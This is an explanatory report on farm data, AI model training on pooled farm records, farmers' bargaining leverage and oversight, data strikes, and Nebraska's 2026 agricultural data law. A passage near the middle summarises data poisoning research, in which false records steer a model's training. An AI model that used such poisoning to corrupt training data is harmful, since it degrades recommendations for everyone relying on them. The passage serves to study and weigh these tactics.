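# Farm data cooperatives and collective bargaining over AI training data

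## How farm data is collected, pooled and used to train models

Farm data is the record of what happens on a farm, including yield maps, planting and spraying logs, soil tests, engine readings and the milk weights of individual cows. Modern machinery produces much of it automatically. Companies collect and store it on online services called platforms, where they also sell tools built on the data. They increasingly combine the records of many farms to train artificial intelligence (AI) models.

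For more than a decade, farmers have used contracts, codes of practice, cooperatives, shared databases and sometimes protest or legislation to try to gain a say in how their data is collected and used. Dairy farmers have been trying for over a century. This say can take two forms, and farmers can have one without the other. Leverage is the power to change the price or terms because the other side would lose something without the farmer's records. Oversight is the power to see how a company uses the records and to refuse a use.

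*Agricultural Data Sharing* (Vilonen and Vivek, 2026), a memorandum for the Colorado legislature, gives an average of half a million raw data points per farm per day. It also cites a survey posted by Purdue University in 2020, in which 82 percent of commercial producers collected yield data and 70 percent shared farm data with at least one cloud provider. Among those who collected no data, 36 percent gave cost as a reason and 10 percent gave privacy.

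### One maize field through a season

The owner of an imaginary 100-acre (40-hectare) maize field in Iowa runs John Deere machines and has an account with FieldView, the platform of the seed and chemical company Bayer. This example uses the two companies' actual terms.

The first record comes from a soil laboratory, which tests cores of earth sent from the field and returns a report on fertility. In most cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Agriculture at Scale* (Chaterji, DeLay and colleagues, 2020), a person then has to attach map coordinates to the figures by hand. The coordinates let an agronomist write a variable-rate prescription, a file that sets how much fertiliser the spreader applies at each spot. The laboratory usually keeps a copy of the results under its own terms of service, and so does the fertiliser dealer if the dealer ordered the test.

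In spring the planter logs how many seeds it dropped per acre, whether it dropped them one at a time (singulation) and where it missed. The sprayer logs where it sprayed and how much. A camera sprayer such as Deere's See & Spray, which detects weeds and sprays those spots, also maps weed pressure and leaf canopy, according to the dealer Koenig Equipment's guide *Using John Deere Operations Center with See & Spray*. At harvest the combine measures grain flow, grain moisture and its own position, and software turns these into a yield map.

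The data goes to Operations Center, John Deere's platform, under terms the farmer accepts with the account. According to its statement on data services, Deere collects 50 to 200 measurements per machine, at intervals from one second to thirty minutes (John Deere, 2025). Deere keeps a copy. Its affiliates and suppliers may receive the data to provide the service, and so may authorised dealers unless the farmer blocks them. If the farmer bought the tractor on credit from John Deere Financial, the loan agreement may let the lender keep reading machine data after the farmer has switched access off. Deere uses prescriptions, notes and photographs only to support the customer or to comply with the law.

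A FieldView account holds a second copy of much of the same season's data. The farmer uploads planting and yield records or links the machines to the account, and the records go to Climate LLC, the Bayer company that runs the platform. In February 2026, Bayer announced that American farmers could also export planting plans from FieldView directly into John Deere's Operations Center, where the plans become work orders for the tractor.

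Satellites photograph fields in visible and infrared light, and unlike with the other sources, a platform can obtain this data without the farmer's agreement. The images don't include the name of the hybrid, the seeding rate or the measured weight of the grain, so companies still depend on the farm for those.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Griffin, Lind and Goeringer, 2026), a paper from Kansas State University's extension service, describes farm data agreements as unilateral contracts, which the company drafts and the farmer accepts. Vilonen and Vivek report a finding that 95 percent of such agreements were difficult to read, and that almost three-quarters required a university education to understand.

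### Raw, aggregated, derived

The Iowa field's records change category as they move, and the categories matter because the farmer's rights change with them.

Raw data is what the machines logged: so many kilograms of grain per second at this latitude and longitude, on this date. Aggregated data combines the records of many farms so that nobody can pick out a single one. Climate offers customers some examples in its *Privacy Statement FAQ*, among them a corn hybrid's performance by soil type and the average yield by management practice in a state. The Iowa field contributes to both figures and is visible in neither. Derived data is whatever a company makes out of the records, such as a planting recommendation, a report or a predictive model. (The Colorado memorandum uses "transformed data" for roughly the same thing.)

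Training data differs from the other categories because it is defined by its use. It consists of the examples from which a model learns to make predictions. A yield map stored as raw data in a farmer's account becomes training data when a company uses it to train a model, with or without the farmer's name attached.

Farmers who use Climate own the records they provide, but Climate owns the aggregated and anonymised information it derives from them, according to the summary of its terms in Ag Data Transparent's *Climate LLC*. Farmers grant the company a licence to prepare derivative works from their records and to use them for research. If a farmer closes the account, Climate deletes the data that identifies the farm but may keep what it has already aggregated or anonymised. These terms set out Climate's position, but who owns farm data in law is a harder question than they suggest.

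### From yield maps to a recommendation

Griffin and colleagues describe the commercial algorithms as proprietary black boxes, so outsiders can't say exactly how any one company trains its models, but the standard method, supervised learning, is well known.

A combine that cuts a strip 9 metres wide at 2 metres per second harvests 18 square metres each second. If its sensor registers 18 kilograms of grain in that second, the yield at that spot is 1 kilogram per square metre, or 10 tonnes per hectare (about 160 bushels an acre). At one reading per second, a 40-hectare field produces about 22,000 readings.

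The data is then cleaned. Readings from the ends of rows, where the machine slows and turns, are unreliable, and monitors from different makers save files in different proprietary formats that someone has to reconcile. This dull work is a large part of the job. *The first job AI found on farm* (Morrison, 2026) reports on four large British farms that share data across 7,500 hectares and so far use AI mainly to extract and standardise records from separate systems.

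Analysts then divide the field into small squares and make a table with one row per square. Each row is a training example that lists the square's conditions (soil type, hybrid, seeding rate, nitrogen, rainfall, last year's crop) and its yield. A model can learn very little from the Iowa field alone, because its owner probably planted one or two hybrids at much the same rate in a single year's weather, and no statistical method can find the effect of something that never varied. Pooled data from ten thousand fields includes dry and wet years, sandy and clay soils, and low and high seeding rates.

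The software fits a model to the table by adjusting the model's internal numbers to minimize the sum, over all the rows, of the squared differences between predicted and measured yields. Analysts then test the model on fields they kept out of the table. Once it predicts those yields reasonably well, they can use it to predict next year's.

The recommendation is the last and simplest step. In an invented but realistic example, the model predicts 10 tonnes per hectare for the Iowa field at 75,000 seeds, 10.3 tonnes at 85,000 and 10.4 at 95,000. Maize sells for $170 a tonne and seed costs $37.50 per 10,000. The first increase adds $51 of maize for $37.50 of seed, but the second adds only $17 for the same cost, so the recommendation is 85,000 seeds. Fertiliser recommendations work the same way, with kilograms of nitrogen in place of seeds.

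Farmers choose what to plant, so if better managers on better soils buy a certain hybrid, a model trained on their pooled data may attribute the effects of soil and management to the seed. Pooling more data does not fix this by itself. Controlled trials help, and seed companies run their own.

### The companies and what they sell

Machinery makers such as Deere collect data as a by-product of selling equipment. Seed and chemical firms such as Bayer want it partly to develop and place their own products, and Climate says it uses aggregated data to develop new seed and to decide how much of each hybrid to produce. Independent platforms such as Farmers Business Network (FBN) and the agronomy company Advanced Agrilytics sell analysis. FBN builds its tools on its members' pooled records. Farm supply cooperatives sell inputs to farmers and advise them. One of these, GROWMARK, launched an AI agent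 in April 2026 that its crop specialists use to advise growers on hybrids, fungicide and nitrogen. The agent draws on data about soils, product applications and past performance, as well as imagery.

Manufacturers vary in how clearly they say which of their products were trained on customers' field data. The clearest statement comes from Carbon Robotics, whose LaserWeeder kills weeds with lasers. In February 2026 the company launched what it calls a Large Plant Model (Kanters, 2026, *Carbon Robotics unveils 'Large Plant Model'*). Its product page, *Carbon AI*, says that LaserWeeders around the world collected the training set of 150 million labelled plants, and that every machine continuously feeds data back. Customers get the improved model automatically.

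Bayer is less direct about its training data. *From Data to Discovery* explains that FieldView's seed scripts use machine learning on satellite images or the farmer's own yield data to divide a field into zones, and that predictive models then suggest how densely to plant each one. It does not name the records behind the density models. But Climate lists informing the agronomic models it delivers through its digital tools among its uses for aggregated customer data, so training on customers' data is very likely.

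Advanced Agrilytics announced TerraSIGNAL in May 2026 as a product built on 15 years of methodology, data models and "field-level intelligence developed by our team". It recommends seeding and nitrogen rates, which farmers can view in Operations Center, according to AgNavigator's *AI-based agronomy* (2026). The company credits its own staff for the field-level intelligence, but the underlying data must have come from someone's fields.

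Other products make more limited use of farm data. Bayer says it trained E.L.Y., a chatbot for agronomists, on internal data, its own trials and its agronomists' expertise. FBN (2023) said its chatbot Norm had no farmer data except what went into aggregated reports, but those reports are made from members' records. Deere's assistant JD, launched on 1 September 2026, answers questions from the farm's own records. *John Deere launches JD, an AI assistant* (Constantin, 2026) gives examples such as comparing fuel use across years and finding the sprayer operator who covers the most acres an hour. A farmer could reasonably welcome this use of their records but object to training a model on everyone's.

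Farmers provide data, and sometimes money, in return for advice, comparisons with other farms and better software. The entry-level See & Spray started at $25,000, according to Messenger News' *John Deere* (2025), while an Operations Center account is free. FBN's *How to Analyze Seed Populations in Seed Finder* explains that members must upload recent yield data and seed invoices to get full access to Seed Finder, its database of seed performance. None of these terms include cash payment for the records. Deere's *Your Farm. Your Data. Your Call* sets out ten data principles. In it, the company promises that it does not sell farm data and says that farmers should receive "clear value" from the data. The principles specify no sum and do not cover the training of AI models.

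### The case for pooling

The industry argues that none of this works at the scale of one farm, and it is right on the central point. Chaterji and colleagues wrote that much of what a farm collects has value only in combination with other local or regional data, and the Iowa field illustrates why. FBN offers members the chance to "turn the world into your plot trial", and reports performance profiles for more than 6,200 seeds from 200 brands, far more than any one farmer could test. Likewise, a weeding machine that has processed images from 15 countries is more useful in a new crop than one that has processed images from a single farm.

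The pool's value to the farmer is less certain. Advanced Agrilytics reports that maize yields rose by an average of 20 bushels an acre over ten years on fields under its system. That is a large gain, but the company is reporting on its own customers, who may differ from other farmers in more ways than their software. In 2020, Chaterji and colleagues listed the lack of proven benefit from sharing data as a main obstacle, though better tools may since have weakened that objection. Even if pooling does create value, how to divide it remains unsettled.

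### The bargaining problem

Griffin and colleagues argue that the value of a yield map used to lie in what it showed about one field, but now lies increasingly in the model that can be trained on thousands of maps. The company owns the model and may sell its predictions by subscription to the farmers whose records trained it.

A single farmer contributes very little of the data on a large platform. FieldView manages more than 220 million acres, so a farmer with 2,000 acres accounts for about one acre in 110,000. If that farmer left, the models would almost certainly perform as before, and both the farmer and the company know it. The few firms that farmers deal with are very large. Deere has nearly 35 percent of American farm machinery sales and an even stronger position in large tractors and combines, according to figures from the advocacy group Farm Action (cited in Cross, 2026, *John Deere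 dominates farm machinery*). Many other organisations buy farm data, including carbon credit companies and governments, but the farmer may never deal with them, because a platform can resell the records if its terms allow it.

The law also gives a lone farmer little to bargain with. Copyright protects original expression, not facts such as yield readings. Privacy law protects information about people, so it hardly covers soil moisture data. Vilonen and Vivek conclude that farm records do not fit cleanly into property or privacy law, and they find no federal statute that covers them. The farmer therefore has to rely on the contract, which the company wrote.

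Deere warns that customers who delete their data may lose some of its services. Once a company has trained a model on a farm's records, it is difficult to remove their influence. Griffin and colleagues suggest judging any arrangement partly by whether farmers can opt out of commercial AI training without losing essential digital services. Climate's FAQ explains how to delete an account but lists no way to keep one while declining the research use.

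## What gives data contributors leverage and oversight

Leverage is the power to change price or terms. It depends on what the other side would lose, so no privacy policy can grant it. A farmer who deletes a Bayer FieldView account exercises a right, but Bayer loses almost nothing. Oversight is the power to see how data is used and to refuse uses. A contract or a law can grant it to one person, regardless of what that person's data is worth.

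Leverage and oversight can exist separately. A group of farms might sell ten years of yield maps to a seed company for a large sum, under a contract that requires no reports. The farms had leverage because the company couldn't get the maps elsewhere. But they have no oversight, and may never learn that the company used the maps to work out which of them would pay more for seed. Another platform might show each farmer a log of every use of their records, with a switch to turn off each use. This gives farmers good oversight, but one who finds the subscription too expensive can't lower the price by turning off every switch, because the models work just as well without that farmer's records.

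Contributors can use refusal for both oversight and leverage. A farmer exercises oversight by refusing one use of their data, and five thousand farmers can gain leverage by withholding their data until the company improves its terms. One person refusing alone achieves very little. According to MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021), the reporter Kashmir Hill cut five large technology companies out of her life for six weeks in 2019. She was miserable, and the companies did not notice.

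### Five questions for any arrangement

Contracts, codes, cooperatives, shared databases, boycotts and laws look very different, but the same questions apply to all of them.

1. Can contributors withhold? They can only if the tractor, the loan and the software still work when the data stops flowing.
2. Can the buyer find substitutes? Other farms' records count as substitutes, and so do satellites and the company's own trials.
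3. Who decides? It may be the company, each farmer separately, or a board that farmers elect and can dismiss.
4. Can contributors see and enforce? A promise about training is worth little if nobody outside the company can check it, or if breaking it costs the company nothing.
5. Who receives the gain? It may reach farmers as cash, cheaper software or better advice, or it may stay with the company.

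Farmers' leverage depends on whether they can withhold their data and whether buyers have substitutes. Their oversight depends on whether they can see how their data is used and enforce the terms. An elected board can strengthen either, but only if it has something to bargain with or access to information about how the data is used. Any assessment should also check whether farmers gain, since they can win a seat on a committee and still be no better off.

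### An invented example

Take an invented developer that trains a yield model on farm records. The model's value depends on the number of farms, n, that supply data:

V(n) = $100 million × n / (n + 2,000)

The model's value rises quickly at first and then flattens as more farms contribute records. Records from 2,000 farms produce a model worth half the maximum, and records from the 10,000 participating farms produce one worth $83.3 million. The value of one more farm's records is approximately the slope of the curve, $100 million × 2,000 / (n + 2,000)², or $1,389 when n is 10,000.

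| Farms that leave | Model's value afterwards | Developer's loss | Loss per departing farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83.3 million | $1,389 | $1,389 |
| 5,000 | $71.4 million | $11.9 million | $2,381 |
| 9,000 | $33.3 million | $50 million | $5,556 |
| 10,000 | $0 | $83.3 million | $8,333 |

The developer's loss per farm rises with the size of the group that leaves, because each departure makes the remaining records scarcer. If 5,000 farms each bargained alone, each could threaten the developer with a loss of $1,389, for a total of $6.9 million. Together they can threaten a loss of $11.9 million, or $2,381 per farm. That is the most the developer would pay to get them back, and a real settlement would be lower.

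### Defection and free riding

The diminishing returns to data that give a group leverage also make the group hard to hold together. Once 5,000 farms have left, the developer has less data, so the records of a single returning farm are worth more to it, at $4,082. The group can win at most $2,381 per farm. The developer can therefore offer $3,000 to any farm that returns, and both will do better than under the best settlement the group could reach.

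The developer could profitably pay more than $2,381 to each of roughly the first 2,165 farms to return. The 2,835 farms still out would then threaten the developer with a loss of only about $1,818 per farm. A bigger strike makes the temptation to return stronger. With 9,000 farms out, the next farm to return is worth about $22,000 to the developer, four times what the group could win for each member.

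Free riding, or benefiting from what a group wins without helping to win it, also weakens a strike. Suppose the strikers win a settlement equal to the developer's entire loss, paid through a better standard contract for all 10,000 farms. One extra striker adds about $4,082 to the total, but that farm receives only 41 cents of it. Meanwhile, the farm loses its recommendations. On the Iowa maize field, the better seeding rate was worth $13.50 a hectare, or $540 for the field. A farmer who compares only these amounts will stay on the platform and hope the neighbours strike, and if all 10,000 farmers do this, no strike happens.

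A group can address both problems by paying gains only to members, by binding members to deliver their data through the group, or by controlling something members need. Dairy record systems use some of these methods. Withholding data jointly also raises antitrust questions.

### Strikes after training, and substitutes

These figures assume that the developer has not yet trained its model. Once it has trained on the records of 10,000 farms, it keeps a model worth $83.3 million whatever the farms do next, and a strike cuts off only the updates. If a year's new records are worth a tenth as much as the original set and their value follows the same curve, a strike by 5,000 farms could cost the developer $238 per striking farm, down from $2,381 before training.

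Contributors therefore have the most bargaining power before they hand over their records. But farmers accept a platform's terms when they open an account, long before they know what the data will train, and their records then flow in automatically. They regain some leverage over time. Seed companies keep replacing their hybrids, so a yield model that gets no data from new seasons will gradually end up covering only seed that is no longer sold.

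Deleting old records would restore more of the threat, but only if the company also had to retrain its models without them, which is hard to do and verify. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) used the term data laundering for the loophole in which a company deletes the records but keeps the model weights it trained on them. They found one American precedent for closing it, a 2021 case in which the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, forced a company to delete both its customers' photographs and the facial recognition models trained on them.

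Substitutes for farm data further weaken the threat to withhold it. Satellite images cover every field, but they miss much of what the planter and the combine record. Companies can collect those records from trial plots, but only on a limited number of soils and in a limited number of seasons. Synthetic data, generated by a crop simulator or another model, is cheap to produce and can fill gaps in the real data, but it must still be calibrated against real fields. If the model that generates it was trained on records from farms that have since left, the developer is in effect still using those records.

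Suppose these sources together can replace 2,000 farms' records. The developer then has a model worth $50 million without any farmers' data. A strike by 5,000 farms costs it $1,587 per farm instead of $2,381, and one by 9,000 costs it $2,857 instead of $5,556. Even mediocre substitutes can weaken a strike, and they weaken the largest strikes most because they replace the first records, which add the most value. Farmers keep the most leverage over the records that are hardest to imitate, such as what someone applied to a field, when, and what the field then yielded.

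### Simulated data strikes

The curve is invented, but measured curves have a similar shape. In a field experiment on an online news service, a reader's personal data made recommendations much more effective, but diminishing returns "set in quickly" (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021, *The Editor and the Algorithm*).

*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes in which a group of users withhold or delete their data but keep using the service. The researchers took a public collection of 1 million film ratings by 6,040 people, removed the ratings of a random group, and retrained a standard recommendation algorithm on the rest. They then counted how many of the films each person liked appeared at the top of that person's recommendations. Strikers received a non-personalized list ranked by each film's average rating. The researchers tested 16 group sizes, with 250 random groups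 at each size, and repeated the experiment on 20 million ratings.

With all the data, the algorithm surfaced 77.4 percent of the films people liked. A strike by 30 percent of users lowered that only to 76.7 percent, but this removed 50.2 percent of the benefit of personalisation, because an impersonal list did almost as well as the personal one even with all the data. In the larger collection, a 30 percent strike removed 37.0 percent of the benefit. Personalisation can be worth a lot of money. The paper cites an estimate of $1 billion for Netflix.

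Most of that second figure was the strikers' own losses. Users who had not joined lost 25.4 percent of their benefit in the small collection and only 4.2 percent in the large one, where 77 percent of users would have had to strike to hurt non-strikers as badly. A farm platform with 220 million acres is more like the large collection, so a strike there would leave the strikers without good advice and their neighbours almost unaffected. A boycott, in which people stop using the service altogether, was far more powerful. With 30 percent of users gone, the small service surfaced only 53.9 percent of liked films. But a farmer who joins a boycott has to do without the software.

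Targeted strikes were more effective. When half the horror fans withdrew, the remaining horror fans suffered about seven times as much as everyone else. The pattern was uneven, and a few unusual groups accounted for much of it. Still, it suggests that potato growers who farm irrigated sand in a single valley, with fields unlike anyone else's, might have more leverage than a much larger group of Iowa maize growers.

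The simulation favoured strikers by assuming that they could delete their past ratings and that the company would then retrain its model. It also assumed that the strike had already happened, which left out the difficulty of organising one. But Vincent and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because they could not measure how many customers would leave when the service got worse.

### Helping a rival, or altering the records

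Contributors can also give their data to a competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"*, simulated a large company with all the data and a small one with only what protesters gave it. If 20 percent of users contributed, the small company got at least 80 percent of the way to the best possible performance on each of two recommendation tasks, an image classification task and a text classification task.

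The reason is again diminishing returns, which here favor the contributors. In the invented example, the developer loses $3.3 million if 2,000 farms leave, but if those farms take copies of their records to a new rival, the rival has a model worth $50 million. The farms can also supply the rival without leaving the developer, since two companies can use the same records. To build a viable business, the rival also needs capital, staff and, in farming, access to the tractor's systems. The threat to supply a rival is credible mainly where farmers can export their records in a form that another company can use.

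A third method is to corrupt the data, which researchers call data poisoning. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which false records meaningfully changed a classifier's behaviour when they made up 3 percent of the training set, or even less than 1 percent. This is a bad option for farmers because a false yield map spoils the neighbours' recommendations along with the company's, may be illegal, and has the same effect as a strike if the company detects and discards it.

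In recent experiments, groups alter their data to steer a system towards what they want. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans inserting one song at well-chosen places in playlists they controlled. Groups with less than 1 percent of the training data raised recommendations of the song by up to 25 times. The playlists remained usable because song order is a matter of taste. Farmers would not have this advantage, since altering a yield map makes its measurements inaccurate.

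In 2025 and 2026, research turned to larger and more complex campaigns. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) studies two groups acting at once on text classifiers and recommendation systems. In the recommendation task, a group's size mattered more than how alike its members were. The paper also cites an older finding by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom that small, homogeneous groups able to punish their members are good at acting together. The two findings are in tension but can both be true, which is a problem for farmers because a group large enough to affect a model may be too large to police.

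*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who agree to rate certain items up so that a recommendation system shows them more often. One of its experiments assumes that 80 percent of the users in one group take part, a level real campaigns are unlikely to approach. The surveys cited in the 2019 strike study found that 28 to 35 percent of consumers in Europe and the United States had ever chosen or avoided a product for political reasons. Theorists have also begun to study what happens when several groups have different aims, in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), and when coordination is noisy, in *Sync or Sink* (2025). These campaigns change what a system does, but none of the experiments tested whether a company would pay to stop one.

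### Why one person's data sells for so little

Economists attribute the low price of data to a data externality, the effect of one person's disclosure on other people. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) give the example of two users whose data are so closely correlated that either one's records reveal nearly everything about the other. The platform values the information about each user at 1, and the first user values her privacy at 1/2, so she sells. The platform can then predict the second user almost perfectly, so she has nothing left to protect and sells for close to zero, however much she cared about her privacy. But the second user's records also expose the first, who can then charge almost nothing either. Competition between platforms does not fix this and may make it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a mediator that would remove from each person's data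 whatever it reveals about others.

The argument depends on people's data being correlated, as they are for neighbouring fields. These fields share rain, soil and often a seed hybrid, so yield maps from half a township give a fair estimate of yields in the other half. A farmer who refuses to share data to keep a landlord or seed dealer from guessing the farm's yields may therefore protect very little. The economic model treats the contributor's loss as a loss of privacy, but many farmers instead want a share of the earnings from the AI model. The invented curve describes that complaint better, and there too other people's records hold down the price.

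*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models a single intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The intermediary has to compensate each person only for how her own disclosure affects her, and as the number of people grows, it captures the total value of the information. The invented example is similar. If the developer paid each of the 10,000 farms what its own records add, it would pay $13.9 million, a sixth of the AI model's value. With 100,000 farms, the share would be 2 percent.

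Bergemann and colleagues also find that when consumers are alike, the intermediary earns more by collecting their data anonymously. A platform may therefore lose nothing by promising to use only aggregated data. The promise still protects the farmer's identity, but it isn't necessarily a concession on price.

### Data as labour, and bargaining over information

People who cannot get a fair price for their data individually could organize on the model of a trade union. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argued that companies treat data as capital belonging to whoever collects it, when it is at least partly the product of users' work. They blamed dominant buyers who benefit from getting data free, and proposed competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" as counterweights. In a companion essay of the same title for the Brookings Institution,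 they suggested that unions could call strikes and certify the quality of the data. Certification might suit farmers, because a group that supplied cleaned yield readings could offer buyers a more useful product as well as threaten to withhold it.

Jonker (2024) argues in *Is Data Labor?* that whether data counts as labour depends on which idea of labour one has in mind. In ordinary thinking, work takes effort and matters to a person's life, and most data contributions do neither. A yield map is an example, since the combine records it while the farmer harvests. But labour law exists mainly because workers bargain from a weak position, and so do people who give data to platforms. Jonker therefore supports rules that would make data strikes and data unions easier.

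The labour analogy holds for bargaining over farm data, because few companies buy the data and each writes its own contract. It breaks down for strikes, because a developer can reuse last year's records, while an employer cannot store last year's labour. A union of data contributors that relied on ordinary strikes would therefore lose leverage each time its members delivered data.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that because buyers can copy information at almost no cost, its price in a competitive market falls towards nothing, and the gains go to whoever has the capital to exploit it. They expect AI to make this worse by making it much easier to extract value from information that is already public. They propose that producers of information pool their rights in joint ventures or other trusted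 intermediaries, which would negotiate with AI companies over terms including payment, limits on later uses, and reports on what the company does with the data. The last two are forms of oversight that a group would use its leverage to win.

The proposal has several parts that depend on each other. Producers have to block unlicensed access to their data, or companies will bypass the negotiators. Governments have to confirm that such ventures do not break antitrust law, which Vincent and colleagues think may be the most basic obstacle. Researchers have to develop better ways of measuring how much particular data contributes to a model, so that both sides can tell a good offer from a bad one. Vincent and colleagues add that contributors with a stake in the result will supply better data.

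This is a position paper and reports no trial of the idea. It mainly concerns journalists, scientists and artists, whose work AI companies can often scrape from the web. Farmers have an advantage over them because most farm records sit behind an account and cannot be scraped. But farmers have usually already licensed those records to the company they would be bargaining with, which puts them at a disadvantage. The proposal mentions free riding only in a footnote and does not say how an intermediary would stop the developer from buying off members one at a time.

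Contributors may also need oversight of the intermediary that represents them. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) distinguishes data unions, which negotiate better terms with companies, from data cooperatives, whose members govern how anyone uses the pooled data, typically with one vote each. A union can therefore win its members a good price while telling them little about what happens to their records afterwards. Members of a cooperative can have full control of their data but little bargaining power if no developer needs it.

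## Ownership, control and access rights in law

Some farm groups and legislators want the law to declare that farmers own their data, as a quicker alternative to forming a union or a cooperative. In April 2026 Nebraska became the first American state to do so. The European Union instead gave the users of machines a right to obtain and share the data, without settling who owns it.

### Owning, controlling and getting a copy

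Ownership is a legal claim that holds against everyone. A landowner can sue a trespasser she has never met, and a data owner could in principle object to use by a company she has never dealt with. Control is the practical ability to decide who uses the data and for what. Griffin and colleagues call ownership "a static legal concept" and treat control as something a farmer must be able to exercise continuously. A right to a copy is narrower than either. The company must hand over the records on request but keeps its own set.

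Ownership, control and access usually go together for a tractor, because whoever drives it away deprives the owner of it. Data can be in many places at once, so different parties can hold each of the three. Under Bayer's terms, an Iowa farmer owns the field's yield records, but Bayer has a copy on its servers and decides, within those terms, what to do with it. If the farmer emails the file to an agronomist, the agronomist has access to the data but neither owns nor controls it. *Shared Yet Owned* (Berisha, Mooney and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 studies, traces the legal form of this separation to Roman law, which divided ownership into the rights to use a thing, to benefit from it and to dispose of it. A farmer can therefore keep the title to a yield map while a company takes most of the benefit.

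### Why existing law leaves the matter to contracts

US copyright law requires a minimum of creativity. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a publisher could copy names and numbers from a Kansas telephone company's directory, because compiling them had taken work but no originality. Much the same reasoning applies to the data in a yield map. Someone who selects and arranges such records in an original way can have copyright in the arrangement but not in the figures themselves. The platform is more likely than the farmer to do that arranging.

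European law also protects databases that took substantial investment to build, whether or not they are creative, which again favors the platform. The EU's Data Act excludes data generated by connected machines from this protection so that manufacturers cannot invoke it to refuse farmers' requests for data.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A farmer who keeps yield maps on a computer in the farm office might qualify for protection, but one who uploads them under terms that let affiliates, suppliers and dealers see them has a much weaker claim. The law may protect the company's model more securely than the farm records used to train it, because only the company's staff can inspect the model and they sign confidentiality agreements.

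Europe's privacy regulation, the GDPR, covers information about identifiable people. A tractor's GPS track can qualify if it shows where a particular farmer was, but the phosphorus content of the soil normally doesn't. Berisha and colleagues cite the objection that this distinction is too abstract, because the same dataset can be personal or not depending on who holds it and what they combine it with.

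Contracts fill the gap, and they seldom mention ownership. In a 2023 study cited by Berisha and colleagues, Kaur and Dara read 141 service providers' agreements and found that only 19 used the word "ownership" about data after its collection or transfer, while 122 referred to access and 103 to control. A contract binds only the parties to it. If a platform passes a farm's records to an analytics firm and the firm passes them to a land investor, the farmer has no contract with the investor to enforce. An industry model contract can improve the terms but doesn't solve this problem, which is the best reason for wanting a property right.

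### Nebraska's Agricultural Data Privacy Act

Nebraska's legislature passed the Act by 49 votes to 0 on 10 April 2026 and the governor signed it four days later. It took effect on 17 July, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Nebraska Signs First-in-the-Nation Agricultural Data Privacy Act Into Law* (2026).

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) covers agronomic, weather, land, livestock, management and sustainability data that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable producer. Section 4 makes the producer the owner of this data and gives them control over it, meaning the power to enjoy substantially all its benefits, to prevent others from doing so, and to transfer those powers. The wording closely resembles the test that American commercial law uses for digital assets such as cryptocurrency, where whoever holds the key can shut everyone else out, but nobody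 holds such a key to a yield map on a company's server. Section 4 also gives the company a nonexclusive right of control for providing services, maintaining equipment and doing any processing the producer has authorised.

The term "producer" covers anyone who owns, leases or rents the farm, land, livestock, device or equipment from which the data comes. When a contractor harvests a rented field, the landlord, the tenant and the contractor all seem to qualify, and the Act has no rule for choosing between them.

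Under Section 5, the Act's main protection, a company may not sell agricultural data without the producer's express written consent, which it must obtain through a conspicuous disclosure separate from the terms of service. "Sale" includes any exchange for something of value, so a swap counts. But two definitions keep model training outside the rule. The Act's list of "services" includes "internal algorithm training", along with repairs, software updates and product improvement. The definition of agricultural data also excludes derived data, which expressly includes "predictive models".

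In a hypothetical example, a grower near Kearney opens an account with a platform in August 2026 and lets the combine upload the maize harvest data.

1. The platform stores the yield records under its nonexclusive right of control.
2. It adds them to a table with other farms' records and trains a seeding-rate model. The Act classes this as a service, and using data to provide a service is not a sale, so the platform needs no signature.
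3. The finished model is derived data. The grower owns no part of it.
4. The platform sells recommendations to the grower and the neighbours, and licenses the model to a seed company. It has sold no agricultural data, so again it needs no signature.

The platform doesn't have to ask the grower before training, or even disclose the training afterward. A lawyer might argue that a service must be one the company provides to the producer, so training for a product the grower never receives falls outside the definition. A lawyer might also argue that "internal" doesn't cover a model the company licenses to others. These arguments are reasonable, but the grower can't take them to court because the Act creates no private right to sue.

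The exclusion of derived data may be even broader. Data counts as aggregated only if it cannot reasonably be linked to a farm, but the definition of derived data has no such condition. Read literally, it would let a company write a report on one named farm's soils and likely yields and sell it to a land buyer without asking the farmer.

Ten kinds of transfer do not count as sales. A platform can pass named, raw records to its affiliates, including a seed company that owns it. The records can also go to a new owner in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy. Other exceptions cover contractors who process the data for the platform, legally required disclosures, fraud prevention, and transfers the producer has directed in writing.

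The Act does prevent a company from selling an identifiable farm's raw records to an outside buyer without permission. A grower who can refuse the sale can also ask to be paid for allowing it. This gives individual growers some leverage over lenders and land investors who want to know what one particular farm yields, because another farm's records can't be used instead. It doesn't give them leverage over developers who want records from thousands of farms.

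An earlier draft of the bill, from 2025, would have given growers more control over AI training, though it did not designate anyone as the owner of the data. According to ArentFox Schiff, it would have prohibited companies from processing a person's agricultural data without written consent and from withholding services from anyone who refused. Producers could also have withdrawn consent, and the company would then have had 30 days to delete the data. The legislature removed these provisions when it rewrote the bill around ownership.

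Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, by seeking an injunction or a civil penalty of $1,000 for each separate violation, which goes to the state and not to the grower. The Act does not define a separate violation. If a platform sold 5,000 growers' records in one file, the penalty could be $5 million or $1,000, depending on whether a court counted each grower or the single file. Companies that break the rules on contracts or data security have 45 days after a written notice to fix the problem, but companies that sell data without consent get no grace period.

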